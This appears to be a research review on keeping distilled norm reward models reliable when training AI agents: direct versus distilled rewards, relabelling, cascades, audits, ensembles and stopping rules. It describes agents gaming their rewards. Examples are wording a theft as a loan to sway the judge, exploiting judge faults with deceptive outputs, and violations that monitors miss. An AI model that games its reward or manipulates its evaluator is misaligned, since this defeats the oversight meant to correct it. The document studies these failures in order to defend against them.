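A small encoder might also be harder to persuade. Language models learn to follow instructions and weigh arguments, which is why text written to look like the judge's own commentary could work on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An encoder trained on game steps has not learned to do either, but a claim that an action is permitted can still change its score, because the claim is part of its input. If most of the labelled steps that mention a loan were permitted, the agent might learn to type "thank guard for lending key" before stealing it.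 In Huang and colleagues' tests, a small judge did worse than guessing when the worse answer looked better on the surface, while GPT-4 did not.

How much persuasion matters depends on what the agent can write. In MACHIAVELLI, the agent picks actions from a list and can't address the judge. In an Infocom adventure, it can write a few words per command. An agent that writes emails or negotiates produces much of the text that the judge reads. A developer can reduce the problem without distilling anything by showing the critic only the game's account of what happened. This doesn't work when the message is the action, as when an agent leaks private information.

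Exploits can also work without persuasion. The answers that fooled Wang's judges were ordinary solutions with a mistake. In one, every step was right except the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. The equivalent for norms would be a violation that looks like normal play, which either the critic or the distilled model could miss.

Exploitation may at least be easier to detect when the copy has many faults that the critic doesn't share. Wang found that few of the answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge also fooled a Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more often, though still in a minority of cases. Liu and colleagues' results follow a similar pattern, in that policies trained on judges without reasoning did not fool the gold judge, but those trained on copies of its reasoning did. As a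 copy improves, the critic shares a larger proportion of the copy's remaining faults, so it becomes less useful for finding them.

### Direct and distilled rewards compared

In 2023, Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward. They trained one policy to summarise online posts using a language model's ratings directly as the reward, and another using a reward model trained on the same language model's preferences. Both models were the smallest size in Google's PaLM 2 family, so the reward model was no smaller than the language model it learned from.

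People preferred the directly trained policy's summaries to those of a baseline fine-tuned on example summaries 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained on the distilled model. When they saw the two policies' summaries side by side, they chose the directly trained policy's 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because distillation loses some of the language model's judgment, and because the distilled model becomes stale as the policy's summaries move away from those the distilled model was trained on.

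Both reasons would apply to norms, but the size of the effect may not carry over. The experiment measured what people preferred after training and didn't check whether the policy had exploited either reward. The direct reward was also a rating from 1 to 10, while the copy had learned from pairs. In Zhou and colleagues' later experiments, reward models trained on ratings did better than those trained on pairs, so part of the direct reward's advantage could come from the ratings.

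Lee and colleagues' results are awkward for distillation in one respect: rewards taken directly from the smallest PaLM 2 model worked at least as well as a reward model trained on labels from the largest. The largest model agreed with human preferences on 78% of pairs, compared with 63% for the smallest. The policy trained with the distilled reward model beat the baseline 71% of the time. However, Lee and colleagues didn't compare the two policies side by side, and they left harmlessness, the task closest to a norm, out of the test of direct rewards.

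Two experiments described earlier provide more mixed evidence. Chen and colleagues' distilled annotator worked as well for the agent as the original, but the environment determined whether the agent succeeded, which leaves less room for exploitation. Tamber and colleagues' agents did better with a judge than with a reward model, but the two rewards used different information.

### The experiment that would settle it

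None of these studies trains one agent on a norm critic and another on a distilled copy in a multi-step task and then counts each agent's true violations. Such an experiment needs an environment where the correct verdict doesn't come from a language model. *NormGym* would suit a first version because its programmed rules determine every verdict. A second version could use MACHIAVELLI's reference labels to cover norms that people actually hold.

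Five groups of agents would separate the possible causes. All of them would have the same task reward, penalty weight and amount of training.

| Source of the norm penalty | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| None | How often the agent breaks the norm when nothing discourages it |
| The programmed rule or reference labels | The fewest violations that this training can achieve |
| The critic, with the full history | The effect of the critic's own mistakes |
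| The critic, with the same short input as the copy | The effect of leaving out context |
| The distilled model | The effect of copying errors |

The fourth group matters because a distilled model is usually given less input than its critic. Without that group, a developer couldn't tell whether a failure came from a weak model or a short input, and only the short input is easy to fix.

At regular intervals, the researchers would collect each agent's steps, judge them with both the distilled model and the critic, and compare those judgments with reference labels. Suppose that, at equal game scores, agents trained on the critic commit four violations per game and agents trained on the distilled model commit nine. If the critic permits three of those nine, the policy has probably exploited three errors inherited from the critic and six introduced by distillation. The main result would be how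 quickly unpunished violations increase in each group. They could increase even if agreement on the original test set stayed the same.

Some violations may have nothing to do with either judge. In NetHack's Oracle task, the agent exploited the environment's own check for success. The second group would show how many violations remain when the penalty is always correct.

The training runs would have to be long. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the most effective deception appeared only after 700 to 1,000 steps, and a shorter experiment would have shown a modest, apparently honest improvement. Each group would also need several runs. Four of Wang's runs used the same policy and the same 7-billion-parameter judge, but three reached h = 0.5 after 51, 88 and 90 steps, and the fourth had not reached it after 150.

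Querying the critic at every step wouldn't be prohibitively expensive. At the prices worked out earlier, the verdicts for a run the size of Chen and colleagues' would cost $70 to $700, depending on prompt length. Two groups use the critic, so with five runs each, the verdicts for all ten runs would cost $700 to $7,000, plus the cost of training the agents.

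## How can a distilled norm model be kept reliable as the policy changes?

The best-supported measure is to have the critic label the current policy's steps and retrain the distilled model on those labels. A developer can also pass uncertain cases to the critic, check random steps, combine several distilled models, and stop training when the distilled model's verdicts drift from the critic's. At best, these measures make the distilled model match the critic, so finding errors inherited from the critic requires a check that doesn't rely on it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of correctness, answer quality and task success, not norms.

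### Relabelling the policy's own steps

Relabelling reduces copying errors on the steps the policy currently takes. Each round requires a new batch of labels and another training run for the small model, and the policy then has to adjust to a changed reward.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested how much the source of the labelled examples matters. They trained three versions of a 32-billion-parameter judge to decide whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, using labels from gpt-oss-120b. They then used the judge's verdicts as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller policy. The three versions differed only in which model had written the solutions in their training data.

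| Source of the judge's training solutions | Policy's average score in five mathematics competitions |
|---|---|
| None (prompted judge) | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy itself | 43.4% |

The policy scored 35.2% before training. All three trained judges had become more accurate on new solutions from the same source as their training data, but only the judge trained on the policy's own solutions worked better as a reward than the prompted judge. The policy trained on that judge's verdicts scored 0.4 to 6.6 points higher than the policy trained on the prompted judge's verdicts in four of the five competitions, and 3.5 points lower in the fifth.

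The experiment also differs from norm distillation in that the judge was far larger than the policy and was trained only once, on the policy's initial solutions, with no relabelling during the run. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on the policy's solutions, the policy did slightly worse than with the same judge untrained (37.8%, compared with 38.8%). A small judge may therefore gain less from such labels.

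Labels from the initial policy also tend to miss rare faults. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) studied this with a model that wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. A language-model judge scored the notes for completeness and gave credit for vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the model had invented them. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra label eight notes, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions to correct the errors those labels revealed.

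Taking the eight notes from the initial policy didn't solve the problem. After training, the share of the policy's notes with three or more invented vital signs had risen from 1.6% to 19.8%. It was 1.0% when the eight notes came from a distribution that Dandapanthula and colleagues call the envelope. To sample from the envelope, they optimise a policy against the uncorrected judge and draw outputs from that policy, giving extra weight to the less likely ones. Optimisation has already steered this policy towards many of the judge's faults, so its outputs are a good place to look for them.

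They measured the saving in labels using a model that answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong only 3.1% of the time, so its own answers rarely showed the judge's fault. Collecting every label needed to correct the judge took more than 14,000 draws from the model, compared with 450 from the envelope. In their theory, if K faults together make up a share ε of the initial policy's outputs, finding them all takes on the order of (K/ε)·log K draws from that policy, but only K·log K from the envelope. With ε near 0.03, the predicted ratio is about 33, which is consistent with the experiment's ratio of at least 31.

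The developer could briefly train a disposable agent against the distilled norm model, have the critic label the agent's steps, and retrain the norm model on those labels before starting the real run. The critic should label some of the agent's less common steps too. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that giving extra weight to unlikely outputs was necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts.

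The distilled model can also change continuously during training, as ONI's did with its newest-first labelling. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained a reward to tell a policy's responses from human ones. The policy exploited a frozen reward through the length of its answers. Refitting the reward on recent responses suppressed this shortcut, but only improved quality when the reward could use certain features.

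*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates a reward model at every training step without new labels, using the model's own scores to sort the policy's latest responses into good and bad examples. This would be risky for a norm model, because if it wrongly permits a theft, that theft could be used as a good example in the next update.

Each retraining should include the old labels as well as the new ones. Once the policy has stopped stealing, its recent steps contain few thefts, and a norm model trained only on those steps might stop detecting them. The policy could then start stealing again.

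### Passing uncertain cases to the critic

In a cascade, the distilled model judges every step and passes the uncertain ones to the critic. This removes copying errors on the steps it passes on. If p is the share passed on, the expected cost per step is

c_S + p·c_T

where c_S and c_T are the prices of one verdict from the distilled model and the critic. With p = 5% and c_S close to zero, the cost is about a twentieth of asking the critic every time. At the earlier prices of $0.0016 for the critic and $0.00002 for the distilled model, it is $0.0001 per step, or a sixteenth.

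The delay falls by less than the cost. In a batch of 128 steps, the chance that at least one goes to the critic is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%, so nearly every batch still has to wait for a reply, although the queue is much shorter.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* found that choosing which cases to send to the judge by uncertainty worked better than choosing the same number at random. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combined a very cheap classifier with Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Its error was lowest when it passed about 8% of requests to Flash, and rose when it passed on more. The error bars overlap widely, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

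Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, tested selective querying with agents that take many steps. Their critic suggests a better action instead of judging a norm. The agent assigns a probability to each available action and calls the critic when it is unsure, meaning that the top two probabilities are within a factor of about 1.2 or that the probabilities are spread widely enough over all the actions.

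On ALFWorld's household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded 78.3% of the time with 2.6 critic calls per task. Calling the critic at every step took 14.7 calls per task and gave a success rate of 74.8%, or 62.0% in another of the paper's comparisons. The extra calls may have lowered the success rate because the critic sometimes gave bad advice.

The weakness of any such scheme is that it never passes on a confident mistake. Park and colleagues list this among their method's failures, and one of their tests suggests how common it could be. In 178 situations from a grid game, they compared the agent's preferred action with that of a rule-based program. In the quarter of situations where the agent was most certain, it still disagreed with the program 17.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% in the least certain quarter. If the agent had consulted the critic only in the less certain half,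 it would have skipped 18 of the 52 disagreements. (Not every disagreement was a mistake by the agent.)

For a norm, the decision to call the critic should depend on the distilled model's uncertainty rather than the policy's, because the policy can be confident in an action that violates the norm, such as stealing. But the distilled model can also be confidently wrong. Suppose the developer sends the critic only steps with violation scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and the distilled model gives "relieve guard of key" 0.1 when the critic would give it 0.9. The critic would never check that step. Training makes this problem worse, because the critic penalizes the violations it does check, so the policy gains most from violations that the distilled model mistakenly gives low scores.

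The share passed on then falls. A falling share can also reflect real improvement, as in Park and colleagues' experiment, where calls per task fell from 2.85 to 1.10 while success rose. The developer therefore can't tell from the share alone whether the improvement is real. Checking the distilled model's confidence on old data isn't enough either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that earlier studies using a judge's probabilities as rewards had not measured calibration on the policy's own outputs during training.

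### Auditing random steps

An audit sends a random sample of the policy's steps to the critic, regardless of how confident the distilled model is. It can therefore reveal confident copying errors, although someone still has to correct them. If a fault affects a share q of steps, the chance that a sample of n steps contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/q.

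| Share of steps affected | Labels for a 95% chance of an example |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An audit of 300 labels costs 48 cents at $0.0016 per label. If a fault affects 0.1% of steps, the audit has only a 26% chance of including an affected step. But if the policy exploits the fault, it will affect more steps, so later audits are more likely to find it.

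A new fault can appear in an audit sample and still go unnoticed. If the two models normally disagree on 3.4% of steps, an audit of 300 steps produces about ten disagreements, and a new fault in 1% of steps adds about three. Detecting that increase reliably from the disagreement rate alone would take about 4,000 labels. Someone should therefore read the disagreements, because three thefts with the same odd wording are easy to recognise among thirteen short descriptions.

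The developer can also audit the steps where exploitation is most likely, which are those that led to a large task reward and received no penalty. Suppose these make up a tenth of all steps and include every instance of a fault that affects 1% of all steps. The fault then affects 10% of this group, so labeling 29 randomly chosen steps from it gives a 95% chance of finding at least one instance. The audit still needs a random sample of all steps to catch faults that don't fit this pattern.

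### Combining several distilled models

A developer can train several distilled models and use the highest violation score among them, which gives the lowest reward. Suppose three models give the reworded theft scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With λ = 5, the highest score reduces the theft's value from 10 to 5.5, so the agent prefers doing the guard a favour, which is worth 6. The average score of 0.4 would reduce the theft's value only to 8.

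This reduces copying errors only where the models make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of thefts independently, all three miss the same theft 0.1% of the time, but if they all miss the same thefts, the figure stays at 10%. Models trained on the same labels are likely to be closer to the second case. The three judges that Huang and colleagues trained on one dataset agreed with one another far more than with GPT-4. Different base models, separate samples of steps and different wordings should help, but if one critic supplies all the labels, the models can still all learn its errors.

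Training and running three models takes about three times as much compute as one, and taking the highest score makes the reward stricter. If each model independently flags 5% of permitted steps by mistake, 14.3% of those steps will receive at least one false flag. The policy may then become too cautious, as some of Tamber and colleagues' privacy agents did when they left out information they should have included.

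Research supports only the modest claim that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The quotation is from the title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Dandapanthula and colleagues cite. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes related methods that penalise outputs with uncertain rewards or merge several models into one. Merging avoids the need to run every model, but the developer can then no longer see where they disagree. A developer may get more from an ensemble by sending steps to the critic when its members disagree. This avoids penalising every permitted step that one member flags.

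### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule limits how long the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, though it doesn't correct them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty didn't stop policies from exploiting a non-reasoning judge, but comparing that judge's scores with the gold judge's during training would have revealed the exploitation.

For a norm, the warning sign is that the distilled model flags fewer and fewer steps while the critic does not. The audits already provide the data to check for this. Suppose each model flags 12 of 300 steps in an early audit, and in a later audit of 300 steps the distilled model flags 3 and the critic flags 15. The critic's increase from 4% to 5% could easily be chance. But both models judged the same steps in the later audit, and the critic flagged at least 12 that the distilled model allowed, which is much harder to explain by chance.

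At that point, the developer should return to the last saved policy for which the two models agreed, relabel, retrain the distilled model and continue from there. With an audit every 50 training steps, this usually loses 50 to 100 steps of training. A developer who continues from the exploiting policy would have to train the exploit out of it.

### A schedule for one run

The following schedule is for a run of 500 training steps and 770,000 verdicts, the size *PAIR* describes, at $0.0016 per critic call. No study has tested this combination, and the right numbers will depend on the norm.

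| Use of the critic | Labels | Cost | What it should reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing before the run | 10,000 | $16.00 | Errors on violations that an agent without a penalty commits |
| Steps from a disposable agent | 1,000 | $1.60 | Faults that a policy finds quickly |
| Relabelling after steps 100, 200, 300 and 400 | 4,000 | $6.40 | Errors on behaviour that is new since the last round |
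| Ten audits, each of 300 random and 100 highly rewarded steps | 4,000 | $6.40 | Faults in 1% of all steps or 3% of highly rewarded ones |
| Uncertain cases, 1% of all verdicts | 7,700 | $12.32 | Errors near the distilled model's threshold |
| Total | 26,700 | $42.72 | |

Calling the critic for every verdict would cost $1,232, and the schedule makes about 3.5% of those calls. Sending the critic 5% of verdicts instead of 1% would add 30,800 calls, more than the whole schedule uses. A developer with little money should probably cut the cascade before the audits, because audits can find confident mistakes that the cascade misses.

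Of the first 10,000 labels, 2,000 should come from random steps and stay out of training. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given kind of step that makes up 0.15% or more of the old agent's play. Each relabelling round adds 1,000 labels, so a new kind of violation in 3% of steps contributes about 30 examples. That may be enough if it resembles violations the model already detects. An unfamiliar kind may need more examples, and the developer can search the policy's recent steps for steps similar to those already found.

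The labels from one audit can be added to the training data for the next round, but each new audit needs fresh steps so that it doesn't test the distilled model on examples it was trained on.

### Errors that the critic shares

Suppose the critic wrongly scores theft from enemies as acceptable, and the distilled model has learned to do the same. Both give stealing the guard's key a 0 when the correct score is 1. The distilled model inherits this whole error from the critic, so there is no copying error to find.

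Every measure in the schedule depends on the critic's verdict, so none can detect this error. The critic labels the theft 0 again when it relabels the step or receives it as an uncertain case. An audit counts this as agreement, however large the sample. An ensemble trained on the critic's labels is likely to permit the theft too. Neither the critic nor the distilled model flags it, so the stopping rule isn't triggered. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, even the gold judge's scores for the deceptive policy kept rising.

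People can check the verdicts without relying on the critic by reviewing steps that both models permitted, especially those that led to a large reward. For example, they could judge 300 steps before the run and another 300 from the final policy, which would take ten hours at a minute per step. Each sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an example of any shared error that affects at least 1% of such steps. The later sample is more likely to reveal an error the policy has exploited, because exploiting it will have made it more common. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* also suggests sending the most uncertain cases to people, which would correct some inherited errors near the norm boundary.

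A different language model is cheaper but less independent. If it recognises a share d of the examples of a shared error, the developer needs about 3/(q·d) labels, or 1,000 when q is 1% and d is 0.3. But if it makes the same mistake on every step of that kind, d is zero and no number of labels will reveal the error. A jury of judges has the same problem when its members share errors. The clinical-note experiment has a similar limitation, because GPT-5.6 Terra took the place of physicians in both labelling and evaluation.

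For some norms, a program can check the judge's verdicts. *VeriCUA* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, using a program that tests whether the task succeeded. It first trains a judge only on examples where a teacher model's verdict matched the program's result. The judge then keeps learning from the live agent's results and receives feedback on whether each verdict was correct. A game's source code could record who owns the key and whether the guard has lent it, although it may not show what the guard's ambiguous remark meant.

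When an outside check finds an inherited error, the developer has to correct the critic before relabelling. A few examples may be enough, since eight well-chosen notes improved the judge's instructions in Dandapanthula and colleagues' experiment. But a new prompt can also change the critic's verdicts on unrelated steps, so the developer should relabel the whole training set. Replacing the 10,000 labels collected before the run costs another $16.
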